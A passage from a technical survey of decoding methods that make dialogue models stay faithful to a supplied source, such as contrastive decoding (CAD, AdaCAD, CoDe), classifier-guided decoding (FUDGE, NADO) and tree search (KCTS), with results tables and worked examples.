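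The researchers then varied $\alpha$ and $p$ on FaithDial, using beam sampling, a version of beam search that draws candidates at random. Each cell below gives the score on PMI-Faith, their own faithfulness measure, then the share of replies in which an automatic grammar checker found errors.

| Cut | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6 | 0.52 / 6.9% | 0.58 / 10.2% | 0.59 / 11.8% | 0.59 / 12.2% |
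| p = 0.75 | 0.52 / 6.4% | 0.60 / 12.0% | 0.61 / 16.3% | 0.60 / 18.6% |
| p = 0.9 | 0.52 / 7.5% | 0.61 / 15.0% | 0.62 / 24.2% | 0.57 / 45.8% |
| p = 1 (no cut) | 0.52 / 7.4% | 0.61 / 16.5% | 0.56 / 54.8% | 0.34 / not English |

Faithfulness peaks at 0.62 with $p = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, but nearly a quarter of the replies at that setting contain grammatical errors. The paper's text gives the peak as $p = 0.6$, which doesn't match these results. Setting $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.25$ keeps most of the gain with far fewer errors. Faithfulness reaches 0.58 and overlap with the reference replies doesn't fall, which is why Nandwani and colleagues recommend settings in this region. The rate of grammatical errors still rises by about half, from 6.9% to 10.2%.

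Increasing the contrast further eventually lowers faithfulness too. With no cut and $\alpha = 1$, the replies are strings of unrelated words, and their PMI-Faith score is well below that of ordinary decoding. PMI-Faith computes the same kind of ratio that PMI-Decode is designed to raise, although with a different language model, so a higher PMI-Faith score is weaker evidence of faithfulness than a higher Q2 score.

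People also judged the replies more faithful when beam search used the contrast. Three annotators per dataset compared 50 pairs of replies from MultiDoc2Dial and 50 from TopicalChat, each with one reply produced with the contrast and one without.

| Share of ratings that were favourable | MultiDoc2Dial, ordinary | MultiDoc2Dial, PMI-Decode | TopicalChat, ordinary | TopicalChat, PMI-Decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
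| Faithful | 52% | 60% | 69% | 80% |
| Relevant | 72% | 75% | 70% | 67% |
| Grammatical | 96% | 92% | 96% | 93% |

The samples are small and the annotators worked at the researchers' own company, though they saw the two replies in random order. On MultiDoc2Dial, the annotators found the contrastive replies slightly more relevant, although their BLEU score was lower. Nandwani and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the fact that many questions have several good answers, while BLEU is computed against only the one in the dataset.

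One example shows how contrast can help relevance. A user back from active military duty asks about a lapse in car insurance, and the document describes exactly this case. Ordinary decoding returns a stock reply that no relevant information exists, which occurs in about 1,800 of the 24,603 training examples. This reply is likely whatever the document contains, so the contrast lowers its score. PMI-Decode instead returns the document's procedure for avoiding penalties, almost word for word.

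The same mechanism makes the method bad at small talk. "Hello!" is about as likely with a document as without one, so its PMI is close to zero, while any token drawn from the document gets a bonus. Nandwani and colleagues report that PMI-Decode could not respond properly to greetings and goodbyes. They suggest combining it with control tokens like those of Rashkin and colleagues, but the system would then have to recognise which turns call for facts.

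### CAD and AdaCAD

Context-aware decoding (CAD), a better-known method for making a model follow a supplied passage, uses nearly the same score. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, write its next-token distribution as follows, with $\kappa$ for the strength of the contrast:

$$P_{\text{CAD}}(v) \;\propto\; P_s(v)\left(\frac{P_s(v)}{P_0(v)}\right)^{\kappa}$$

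The logarithm of the right-hand side is $(1+\kappa)\log P_s(v) - \kappa \log P_0(v)$. Dividing by $1+\kappa$ doesn't change the order of the tokens, so CAD ranks them exactly as PMI-Decode does with $\alpha = \kappa/(1+\kappa)$. Jiang and colleagues use a strength of $\kappa = 1$ in their tests, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0.5$. At this setting, without a cut, more than half of the FaithDial replies from BART-Large contained grammatical errors.

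A fixed strength $\kappa$ applies the same contrast to every token, even where the source is irrelevant. AdaCAD replaces $\kappa$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions with and without the source, recalculated at each token. This divergence is the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to their midpoint. It is 0 when the source doesn't change the prediction and, measured in bits, reaches 1 when no token has nonzero probability under both distributions.

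AdaCAD therefore adjusts the predictions more gently, sometimes too gently. In the museum example, "18" becomes more likely than "12" under CAD once $\kappa$ exceeds 0.143. If the notice leaves the relative odds of all the unlisted tokens unchanged, the divergence is only about 0.12, so AdaCAD still picks "12".

### Hiding the source to keep replies expressive

Contrasting the two predictions also encourages copying, because the source raises the probability of its own words the most. Yang and colleagues, whose 2025 comparison of greedy decoding with sampling is discussed above, also tested CAD on FaithDial with Llama2-7B. The table includes their own method, CoDe. Higher scores are better in every column, and the last score falls when a reply copies long runs of words from the source.

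| Method | Judged faithful | Variety of wording | Fit with the conversation | Rewording of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 86.9% | 31.4 | 57.3 | 30.0 |
| Top-k sampling | 75.3% | 36.2 | 57.2 | 34.5 |
| CAD | 90.4% | 29.2 | 52.8 | 21.7 |
| CoDe | 90.8% | 35.6 | 57.6 | 29.9 |

CAD's replies were more faithful than those from greedy decoding, but they did worse on the other three scores. Two methods are designed to avoid this by giving the prediction *without* the source a positive role. Without the source, the model has nothing to copy, so it must use its own wording.

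The earlier of the two is DoGe, from Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*. It switches the source on and off from one token to the next according to how confident the model is. Its measure of confidence combines the probability of the top token, $p_{\max}$, with the entropy $H$ of the whole distribution, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens:

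$$F = \sqrt{\frac{p_{\max}}{H + 1}}$$

After "The museum opens", the model is very likely to continue with "at" even without a notice. If "at" has a probability of 0.95 and the entropy is 0.4 bits, $F$ is 0.82. For the hour, the model without the notice might give its top candidate a probability of only 0.30, with an entropy of 3 bits, and $F$ drops to 0.27.

DoGe hides the source from the model when the model's confidence without it is above a set threshold, or when adding it would lower confidence. In either case, it draws the next token by nucleus sampling. Otherwise it shows the model the source, takes the four most probable tokens and reranks them. The reranking favours tokens that attend strongly to the source or bring the reply closer to it in meaning, and penalises repetition.

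This rule is weakest in the second case. The researchers reason that if the source lowers confidence, it must be irrelevant to the current token. But confidence also falls when the source contradicts what the model learned in training. For example, the model might assign nearly all its probability to an age limit of 12 without the notice, but split it between 12 and 18 with the notice. The rule would then hide the notice, and the reply would almost certainly give the wrong age. High confidence without the source would have led to the same result.

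The tests used Llama-2 chat models with three examples in the prompt, and such errors did not outweigh the gains from reranking. On FaithDial with the 7-billion-parameter model, a trained classifier labelled 48.0% of DoGe's replies faithful, compared with 46.2% for beam search, 36.5% for greedy decoding and 29.2% for nucleus sampling. DoGe's replies also had a larger share of distinct word pairs than those of the other three methods. Beam search was more faithful than DoGe on Holl-E, a set of conversations about films (39.9% to 37.4%), and slightly more faithful on the unfamiliar topics of Wizard of Wikipedia.

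Yang and colleagues then removed parts of DoGe to test what each contributed on FaithDial. Without the switch, 47.7% of replies were faithful, almost the same as with it, but the share of distinct word pairs fell from 47.5% to 43.4%. Without the reranking, only 35.1% of replies were faithful, slightly fewer than under greedy decoding. Nearly all of the gain in faithfulness therefore comes from the reranking, while the switch adds some variety.

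CoDe replaces the switch with a blend. Its first step combines the two predictions with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$P_{\text{blend}}(v) \;\propto\; P_0(v)^{1-w}\, P_s(v)^{w}$$

The weight on the source, $w$, rises with the model's confidence when the source is in its input and falls with its confidence when the source is left out. It also rises when the two predictions diverge, on the reasoning that a divergence signals a conflict in which the source should take priority. At the setting Yang and colleagues recommend, $w$ is 0.75 when the two predictions are identical, and higher when they differ but are equally confident.

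CAD raises $P_0$ to a negative power, whereas this blend raises it to a positive one. The first step therefore moves the reply away from the source compared with ordinary decoding. In the museum example, the odds of "12" over "18" are 1.3 to 1 with the notice, and blending with $w = 0.75$ raises them to 2.2 to 1. The second step has to make up for this. It reranks the top candidates by their similarity to the source's tokens and their attention to the source, and these two scores together carry more weight than the blended probability.

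Tests of CoDe's parts are consistent with this account. Without reranking, the share of replies judged faithful fell from 90.8% to 85.5%, below the 86.9% of greedy decoding. Reranking without the blend kept the share at 90.8% and gave more varied wording than greedy decoding. Adding the blend improved the rewording of the source and the fit with the conversation. Five annotators compared replies to 200 test turns. For creativity, they preferred CoDe to CAD 5.5 times as often as the reverse, and CoDe to greedy decoding 1.25 times as often as the reverse.

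Newer models leave less for such methods to correct. With Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, CoDe raised the share of faithful replies from 92.2% to 94.0%. With Qwen2.5-14B, it raised the share from 91.9% to 92.6%, and CAD made no difference. The blend also improved wording less at that size, raising variety only from 37.8 to 38.6.

### Removing the conversation instead of the source

A source can also mislead by containing too much. If a visitor asks about Sunday hours, the sentence about Mill Street is a distraction, and a method that rewards every word of the notice makes the distraction stronger. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation*, therefore contrast the model with a version of itself that sees the source and the user's latest message but none of the earlier conversation. What this second run favours is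 what the source triggers regardless of the conversation, and the method subtracts it:

$$v^* = \arg\max_v \big[\, P(v \mid \text{conversation, source}) - \lambda_i\, P(v \mid \text{latest message, source}) \,\big]$$

The idea comes from causal inference, where researchers estimate the effect of a factor by asking what would have happened without it. Here the factor is the conversation, and the run without it is the counterfactual. The weight $\lambda_i$ shrinks to 30% of its previous value with each token, because the two runs share the reply written so far and become increasingly alike. The subtraction therefore mainly affects the start of the reply, which often determines its topic.

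Yu and colleagues tested the method on KdConv, a set of Chinese conversations about films, music and travel. Three annotators labelled each reply as factual, generic or spurious. With GLM, a 10-billion-parameter model, the share of spurious replies fell from 38.95% to 17.33%, and the share of factual ones rose from 46.11% to 61.65%. The three percentages for unmodified GLM add up to 105, so at least one of them is wrong. But a second model, with 2.9 billion parameters, showed a similar drop in spurious replies, from 49.75% to 30.45%. "Factual" in this test includes correct statements that the source doesn't support, so the gain reflects accuracy as well as faithfulness to the source.

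The effect was weaker in live conversation. Fifty people chatted with GLM, with and without the method, and another fifty rated its replies. The hallucination score fell by 15%, from 0.226 to 0.191 on a scale from 0 to 1, and contradictions of the earlier conversation fell by 31%. Ratings for coherence and informativeness dropped by about 1% or less. In an online trial in May 2022 with more than 300 participants, conversations averaged 32.3 rounds with the modified system and 30.5 with the original.

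### Damage to answers that were already right

Most turns in a conversation don't need correcting, so a decoding method that fixes errors can still do more harm than good if it also changes correct replies. Work from 2026 found that contrastive decoding often changes correct answers. The tests used questions with short answers, for which correctness is easier to check than in dialogue.

Jiang and colleagues explain part of the damage by placing the methods on a single scale:

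$$P_\tau(v) \;\propto\; P_0(v)^{1-\tau}\, P_s(v)^{\tau}$$

At $\tau = 0$ the formula gives decoding without the source, and at $\tau = 1$ it gives ordinary decoding with the source. CoDe's blend lies between the two. CAD uses $\tau = 1 + \kappa$, which is above 1, so it amplifies every difference the source makes to the predictions, including differences unrelated to facts, such as a small change in the probability of stopping.

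The result depends on the model. When asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama3-8B answered "Sudan" at $\tau = 0.75$, but at $\tau = 2$ it went on to copy the passage. Qwen2.5-7B tended to stop too early instead and shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". Mistral-7B produced rows of underscores and scraps of web pages.

These failures substantially reduce accuracy when the passage is reliable. On Natural Questions, a standard set of search queries with supporting passages, CAD lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 31.6% to 14.8% with Llama3-8B and from 60.4% to 21.9% with Qwen2.5-7B. AdaCAD lowered it by only about three points with each model. Exact matching penalizes extra words, but a more lenient score that gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer also fell sharply under CAD.

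Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the damage in *Accept or Repair*, using six instruction-tuned models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and a contrast strength chosen on separate data. On ordinary passages, which agree with what the models learned in training, CAD turned 12.2% of the initially correct answers into errors. Some of these errors are due to chance, because the models sampled their answers, but resampling without CAD caused fewer errors. On passages altered to contradict what the models learned in training, CAD raised the average score from 60.3 to 68.1.

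Their remedy is to check the plain answer before using any contrast. The procedure, Accept-or-Repair, has three steps:

1. Sample an answer in the ordinary way. If it occurs in the passage as a run of whole words, return it unchanged.
2. Otherwise, sample an answer without the passage, to find out what the model would say from memory. Reject any replacement that repeats this answer if the passage favours another one.
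3. Try CAD, then a second contrast, against a prompt that instructs the model to ignore the passage. Return the first replacement that occurs in the passage and survives step 2. If neither does, fall back on a replacement that at least states an answer and survives step 2, or failing that on the original answer.

| Method | Altered passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
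| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| CAD, only for answers not found in the passage | 68.3 | 76.0 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 |

The third row isolates the effect of checking first, which removes CAD's loss on ordinary passages and keeps its gain on altered ones. The full procedure spoiled only 4 of 24,639 correct answers on ordinary passages. Contrast is still useful for repair, since the average score fell by 3.0 to 3.9 points when Lee and colleagues replaced it with fresh samples from an ordinary or a stricter prompt.

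The check in step 1 would work less well for dialogue. For one-sentence answers, Lee and colleagues ignore function words and words from the question, and accept the answer if all its remaining words occur in the passage. "The museum opens at 8 on Sunday" passes this test because "opens" and "8" both occur in the sentence about the staff entrance, so the method would keep this false reply without trying to repair it. A friendly reply that adds a few words not found in the passage would fail the test and trigger an unnecessary repair.

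### When the source itself is wrong

If the source is wrong, the same contrast makes the wrong answer more likely. Suppose a passage gives Lyon as the capital of France. A model might favour "Paris" by 9 to 1 without the passage and "Lyon" by 4 to 1 with it. On Jiang and colleagues' scale, "Paris" is still favoured at $\tau = 0.5$, by 3 to 2. Ordinary decoding picks "Lyon", and at $\tau = 2$, which is CAD at strength 1, the odds for "Lyon" grow to 144 to 1. When Jiang and colleagues tested this question, all four models answered "Paris" without the passage and "Lyon" with it, under ordinary decoding and under every contrastive method beyond $\tau = 1$.

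Jiang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), can move $\tau$ in either direction from 1. At each token it compares each prediction's highest probability. If the prediction with the source has the larger one, ARR sets $\tau$ above 1, and otherwise below 1. The distance from 1 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions, so $\tau$ stays between 0 and 2.

To test this, they first asked each model questions without a passage to find out which ones it could answer correctly. They then supplied passages that were right or wrong. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from Qwen2.5-7B.

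| Method | Memory wrong, passage right | Memory right, passage wrong | Both right | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 89.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 | 60.4 |
| CAD | 25.8 | 0.3 | 36.3 | 21.9 |
| AdaCAD | 81.3 | 0.8 | 82.3 | 57.2 |
| ARR | 85.8 | 15.8 | 88.3 | 48.4 |

Across the four models, ARR gave the right answer despite a wrong passage in 16% to 33% of cases, compared with 1% to 5% for greedy decoding. The paper describes this as a gain without loss elsewhere, which is too strong. When the passage was right and the model's memory wrong, ARR did worse than greedy decoding on three of the four models, by two to four points. On Natural Questions, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by twelve points. Even at its best, ARR failed on two-thirds of the wrong passages, since a model can be very confident in a prediction it took from a false source.

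Lee and colleagues score the same situation the opposite way. When they give a model an altered passage, they count the passage's answer as correct and the true answer from memory as an error. A method can't do well on both tests, because they differ on whether to trust the passage or the model's memory. By definition, a faithful reply follows the source even when the source is wrong, so ARR's successes against wrong passages are unfaithful. DoGe also departs from the source whenever it relies on the model's memory, yet Yang and colleagues warn that it will still pass on misinformation from a faulty source and advise users to check the source first.

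In the museum example, it makes sense to trust the notice. The model may correctly predict the capital of France without a source, but it can't reliably predict when one museum opens on Sunday, and a confident prediction of 9 could come from other museums' opening hours. There is more reason to give weight to what the model learned in training when an assistant answers general questions from web pages of mixed quality. ARR treats the two cases alike because it compares only how concentrated the two predictions are and uses no information about where the source came from.

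## Classifiers and search that judge unfinished replies

Contrastive decoding favours tokens that the source makes more likely, even when the resulting statement misuses the source. A more direct approach is to train a classifier to estimate the probability that the source supports everything in a reply. Classifier-guided decoding uses such estimates to choose each token.

Bayes' rule shows how to combine the classifier with the language model. If $c$ means that the reply meets the criterion, here faithfulness, then

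$$P(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; P(y \mid x)\, P(c \mid x, y)$$

A reply's new probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by the classifier's estimate. For a single token $v$, the rule gives the correction that masking under a grammar leaves out, with "faithful" in place of "legal":

$$P(v \mid x, y_{<t}, c) \;\propto\; P(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, P(c \mid x, y_{<t}v)$$

The last factor is now the probability that the finished reply will be faithful if it begins with these tokens and the model writes the rest.

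Suppose a visitor asks when a museum closes on Sunday, and the model has to answer from a notice that gives the hours as 10 to 5 and contains no founding date. The model starts its reply with "Open" 60% of the time and with "The" 40% of the time. Nine in ten of the replies that start with "Open" read "Open since 1890, the museum closes at 5", with a date the model made up, and the tenth is the faithful "Open until 5". Of the replies that start with "The", nine in ten are faithful. Neither word is false by itself, but "The" more often leads to a faithful reply. Multiplying each word's probability by the share of its replies that are faithful gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for "Open" and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for "The". After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, "The" has a probability of 86%.

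### Why half a sentence misleads a classifier

An ordinary faithfulness classifier can't supply the forecast, because it was trained on complete replies. A fragment such as "Open since" makes no claim that a source could support or contradict, and it is unlike anything in the training data, so there is little reason to trust the score the classifier gives it.

Reward models for complete replies have the same weakness, and how serious it is depends on where the text stops. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, cut replies at points where the language model's uncertainty about the next token was high, because a new unit of meaning often begins there. In tests with Llama 7B on pairs of replies that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, a reward model distinguished better from worse partial replies almost as accurately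 as it did complete ones. Its scores for these partial replies also predicted the complete replies' scores better than when the replies were cut in other ways.

With this method, the system checks "Open since 1890" only once the segment is complete, when the invented date is already in the reply. It can then discard the segment and sample another, but to steer away from the date beforehand, it needs a classifier trained on unfinished text.

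### Three ways to label unfinished text

A classifier that judges unfinished replies needs training labels for fragments like "Open since". Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, gave each fragment the label of the finished text it came from. During generation, FUDGE applies the classifier to the model's 200 most probable next tokens. Following Bayes' rule, it multiplies each token's probability by the classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished text will meet the criterion. FUDGE can't guarantee that the text will meet the criterion, since these estimates are approximate.

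A test on poetry illustrates the forecasting. GPT-2 Medium had to complete couplets from 154 first lines by Shakespeare, keeping the metre, rhyming with the first line and ending a sentence. It never met all three requirements unaided. FUDGE, with one classifier for each requirement, met them all 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model, although its lines were less grammatical than the unaided model's. In one couplet, the tenth syllable had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, FUDGE added "pretty", which left exactly one syllable for "clear".

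FUDGE combines several criteria by adding the logarithms of the classifiers' estimates, which is equivalent to multiplying the estimates. This is correct only if the criteria are independent given the text so far. Suppose half the possible continuations of a reply are faithful and half are relevant. Multiplying gives a 25% chance of meeting both criteria. But if all the faithful continuations are irrelevant because they copy sentences about something else, the true chance is zero.

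Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, objected that FUDGE's classifier may learn from text that the language model didn't write. If people usually follow "Open" with "until", a classifier trained on human replies will approve of "Open", although this model usually goes on to invent a date. (In the poetry test, Yang and Klein did train on GPT-2's own output.)

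The NADO method samples replies from the language model itself, runs a pass-or-fail test on each finished reply and uses the result as the label at every position. The harmless word "Open" therefore gets a failing label whenever an invented date follows. But a well-trained network learns the average label over many samples. One in ten of the replies that start with "Open" passes, so the network gives "Open" a score of 0.1, the forecast that Bayes' rule requires.

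NADO's training also penalises estimates that are inconsistent with one another. The chance of success at the start of the reply should equal the average over the possible first tokens, which is 0.06 + 0.36 = 0.42 in the example. Meng and colleagues prove that consistency stops errors from building up. If every estimate is within a factor of 1.1 of the truth, their bound on the KL divergence from the ideal distribution is 4.0 for a 20-token reply, but only 0.19 at any length if the estimates are also consistent.

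In a translation test, NADO produced more formal output than FUDGE and scored three points higher on BLEU. The other test was on including required keywords, and neither test concerned faithfulness. *DiNADO* (2023) later identified design flaws in NADO's original implementation and proposed fixes.

In *KCTS*, Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023) applied classifier-guided decoding to faithful dialogue. They were concerned that the earlier labels teach a classifier to associate harmless words with hallucination. Their scheme, reward inflection point approximation (RIPA), labels every token before the first unsupported one 1, and labels that token and all later ones 0. The table shows how the three schemes label the reply with the invented date, leaving out punctuation.

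| Scheme | Open | since | 1890 | the | museum | closes | at | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE, with one random cut | – | 0 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| NADO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RIPA | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row follows Choi and colleagues' description of FUDGE, in which training cuts each reply at one random point, here after "since". Yang and Klein write that the classifier learns from every prefix, which would make the first row the same as the second. FUDGE would then differ from NADO mainly in where its training text comes from. Under RIPA, "the museum closes at 5" gets zeros even though the notice supports it, because the reply can't become faithful once it contains the invented date.

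RIPA's labels are cleaner, but they record whether a reply has already gone wrong, not how likely it is to go wrong later. Choi and colleagues inaccurately describe them as the expected faithfulness of the finished reply. RIPA labels "Open" 1 even if nine in ten of its continuations invent a date. A perfect RIPA classifier would therefore leave the odds between "Open" and "The" at 60 to 40. It would reject "1890" two tokens later, but by then the reply would already read "Open since", and any other date would be invented too.

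The researchers had no human labels for individual tokens, so they made training data in two ways. They paired human replies with the wrong source and labelled every token 0. They also cut human replies at a random point, had a language model finish them at a high temperature, and labelled everything the model added 0. In this second kind of data, the 0 labels start where the model took over, which may be several harmless words before the first false claim. A classifier could also do well on it just by recognising erratic machine-written text. The first kind of data discourages this because only a comparison with the source reveals the error.

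### Searching ahead

Knowledge-Constrained Tree Search, or KCTS, makes up for RIPA's lack of foresight by exploring several tokens ahead before it commits to one. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go. The tree consists of possible continuations of the reply, and each round of the search has four steps:

1. **Selection.** Start at the end of the reply so far and follow the tree until reaching a token whose continuations haven't been added yet. At each branching point, take the token $v_i$ with the highest value of
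$$\bar f_i + a\, P(v_i)\, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_i}$$
Here $\bar f_i$ is the average RIPA score found on that branch, $n_i$ is the number of visits to the token and $N$ is the number of visits to its parent. The first term favours branches that have scored well. The second favours tokens that the language model finds likely and the search has rarely tried, and $a$ sets how much this counts.
2. **Expansion.** Add the model's most probable next tokens as new branches.
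3. **Evaluation.** Score the text up to the selected token with RIPA. The standard procedure would write the reply to its end and score that, but this is slow and the result varies a lot from one attempt to the next.
4. **Backpropagation.** Update the averages and visit counts of all the tokens on the path.

After a fixed number of rounds, the first token with the most visits joins the reply, and the search starts again from there.

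Suppose RIPA gives 0.95 to any text without an invented date and 0.05 to any text with one. We set $a$ to 1, count the starting position as one visit, and follow only the most likely continuation of each opening.

| Round | Value of "Open" | Value of "The" | Text scored | RIPA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Open | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 0.57 | Open since | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 0.69 | Open since 1890 | 0.05 |
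| 4 | 0.95 | 0.80 | Open since 1890, the | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.89 | The | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 1.44 | The museum | 0.95 |

The search finds the invented date in round 3 and switches to "The" in round 5. After ten rounds, "The" has six visits and "Open" has four, so the reply begins with "The". If the search had stopped after seven rounds, "Open" would have won by four visits to three.

### What KCTS achieved

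Choi and colleagues tested KCTS on the unfamiliar topics of Wizard of Wikipedia. They used Flan-T5-XL, a Google model with 3 billion parameters, without changing its weights, and gave it the correct source sentence each time. UniEval, an automatic evaluator, scored the replies from 0 to 100 for groundedness (faithfulness to the source), naturalness and coherence with the conversation. The last column shows how closely the reply's wording matches the source.

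| Method | Groundedness | Naturalness | Coherence | Similarity to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 75.70 | 71.69 | 82.21 | 37.07 |
| NADO | 81.10 | 74.14 | 88.35 | 50.10 |
| FUDGE | 83.53 | 73.68 | 88.20 | 54.04 |
| Tree search, FUDGE-style classifier | 83.90 | 74.54 | 88.16 | 54.21 |
| FUDGE's weighting, RIPA classifier | 87.86 | 70.27 | 90.51 | 56.58 |
| KCTS | 91.78 | 62.32 | 92.78 | 51.90 |
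| Fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL, unguided | 95.16 | 76.44 | 92.36 | 37.79 |
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | 96.15 | 57.62 | 96.41 | 39.71 |

Replacing FUDGE's classifier with RIPA raised groundedness by 4.3 points, and adding tree search raised it by another 3.9. With the FUDGE-style classifier, search added only 0.4. This fits the difference in labelling, since the FUDGE-style classifier is already trained to forecast the finished reply, so search helps it less than it helps RIPA, which detects only errors already made.

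Fine-tuning the same model gave higher groundedness and naturalness than any of the decoding methods, with much less copying. Choi and colleagues avoid fine-tuning because of its cost and because it can damage a model's other abilities.

Much of KCTS's benefit comes from guiding the first few tokens. When the researchers guided only the first five, groundedness was 85.87, which is nearly two-thirds of full KCTS's improvement over the unguided model. Guiding the first 16 raised it to 89.99. A faithful opening apparently helps the model stay faithful to the source, just as one invented fact tends to lead to others. Yu and colleagues relied on the same idea when they concentrated their correction on the start of the reply.

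People also rated the KCTS replies as more faithful. Three raters, two of whom co-wrote the paper, scored 100 replies from each system on a scale of 1 to 3 and marked those that copied the source unnaturally.

| Replies | Fluency | Relevance | Groundedness | Unnatural copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided Flan-T5-XL | 2.64 | 2.30 | 1.95 | 12% |
| FUDGE | 2.82 | 2.35 | 2.19 | 21% |
| KCTS | 2.92 | 2.55 | 2.37 | 17% |
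| ChatGPT | 3.00 | 2.73 | 2.62 | 4% |

ChatGPT still scored highest on every measure. Among replies that the raters agreed were not copies, groundedness still rose from 1.81 to 2.24 with KCTS, so copying alone doesn't explain the gain.

The automatic and human evaluations seem to conflict on how the text reads. UniEval's naturalness score fell by more than nine points from the unguided model to KCTS, while the human score for fluency rose from 2.64 to 2.92. The automatic score looks like the weaker evidence, because it was lowest for ChatGPT in the table above, although the raters gave ChatGPT full marks for fluency. But naturalness and fluency differ slightly. A sentence copied from an encyclopaedia can be fluent and still sound odd in a chat, and the raters found more unnatural copies with KCTS than without it.

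### ECO decoding: a control strength for each token

The classifier can also have too much or too little influence. Many systems raise its estimate to a power $\lambda$, the control strength, which is fixed for the whole reply. A large $\lambda$ can cause a mistake where grammar leaves only one sensible next word, while the same $\lambda$ may be too weak to have any effect at other points.

Shin, Kim and Ko (2025), in *ECO Decoding*, adjust the strength at every token using entropy, the measure of spread that DoGe also uses. At each step ECO takes the model's most probable candidates and computes two kinds of entropy. One comes from the language model's probabilities for the candidates. The other comes from a classifier's scores for them, rescaled to sum to one, and there is one such entropy for each attribute that the operator wants to control. Each entropy $e$ gives an exponent

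$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{1}{1+e}$$

and the next token follows

$$P'(v) \;\propto\; P_{\text{LM}}(v)^{\alpha_{\text{LM}}} \prod_j P_j(v)^{\lambda \alpha_j}$$

where $P_j(v)$ is classifier $j$'s estimate that the reply will have attribute $j$ if $v$ comes next. By this formula, whichever distribution is more decisive gets more weight.

Suppose the museum wants its assistant to sound cheerful. After "The museum opens", the language model gives "at" most of the probability, with an entropy of 0.2, so its exponent is 1.83. The classifier scores all the candidates as about equally cheerful, with an entropy of 2.3, so its exponent is 1.30 and its strength relative to the language model is $0.71\lambda$. At the start of the reply, the language model might have an entropy of 3 and the classifier, which scores "Great" clearly higher than the other candidates, an entropy of 0.5. The exponents are then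 1.25 and 1.67, and the relative strength rises to $1.33\lambda$. Since every exponent lies between 1 and 2, the relative strength always stays between half of $\lambda$ and twice $\lambda$.

ECO needs no training of its own, so Shin and colleagues could add it to three existing systems, FUDGE, Director and DASC. Director and DASC build the classifier into the language model so that it scores the whole vocabulary at once. The researchers mainly used DialoGPT, a language model with 176 million parameters. The attributes were the emotion of the reply, such as happiness or anger, and its dialogue act, such as informing or asking. They tuned $\lambda$ for each system until its grammar score matched that of the uncontrolled model. This makes the comparison fairer than the tests of SITAlign, where the methods differed on both criteria at once.

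The table gives the percentage of replies with the intended attribute, first with fixed strength and then with ECO, as judged by separate classifiers.

| Data and system | Emotion alone | Act alone | Emotion, controlling both | Act, controlling both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog, FUDGE | 77.0 → 81.0 | 41.1 → 46.4 | 66.2 → 66.4 | 44.2 → 45.6 |
| DailyDialog, Director | 79.9 → 82.8 | 71.0 → 71.6 | 80.5 → 81.2 | 60.7 → 61.2 |
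| DailyDialog, DASC | 74.7 → 75.7 | 42.6 → 47.2 | 75.2 → 77.2 | 51.2 → 54.1 |
| MultiWOZ, Director | 74.0 → 75.3 | 67.3 → 67.9 | 63.6 → 66.5 | 49.3 → 52.6 |
| MultiWOZ, Director on Llama 2 7B | 65.7 → 68.5 | 40.9 → 42.5 | 59.6 → 65.8 | 23.9 → 28.9 |

ECO improved accuracy in every case, though sometimes by less than a point. On MultiWOZ, it helped more when the system controlled both attributes, but with FUDGE on DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations, it helped less. Human raters also preferred ECO when they scored a small sample of Director's DailyDialog replies from 1 to 5. For example, the score for expressing the right emotion rose from 2.82 to 3.19.

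The benefit is doubtful for larger models that follow instructions. With Llama 2 7B on DailyDialog, ECO raised emotion accuracy only from 75.4% to 75.7%. When Shin and colleagues told Llama 2 which emotion to express, without controlling decoding, accuracy was 76.3%.

None of these attributes is faithfulness. MultiWOZ has a database, but the test measured only emotion and dialogue act, so a cheerful reply with the wrong train time would count as a success. A faithfulness classifier could replace $P_j$, but ECO's rule would then need testing again, because it gives the language model the largest exponent when the model is most certain. This suits an attribute like emotion, where the extra weight usually keeps the reply grammatical, but a model can also be certain of a wrong opening time.

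### Checking whole sentences, and newer models

One way to avoid judging fragments is to check the reply after every sentence. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Synchronous Faithfulness Monitoring for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a monitor, SynCheck, that combines four kinds of evidence about each new sentence:

- how probable its tokens were
- how uncertain the model was while writing it
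- how far the source changed the model's predictions
- whether a separate entailment checker finds that the source supports it

A small trained model turns these into one score. With Llama 2 7B, the best version ranked a faithful sentence above an unfaithful one 83% of the time on average, compared with 80% for the best existing checker and 50% for guessing.

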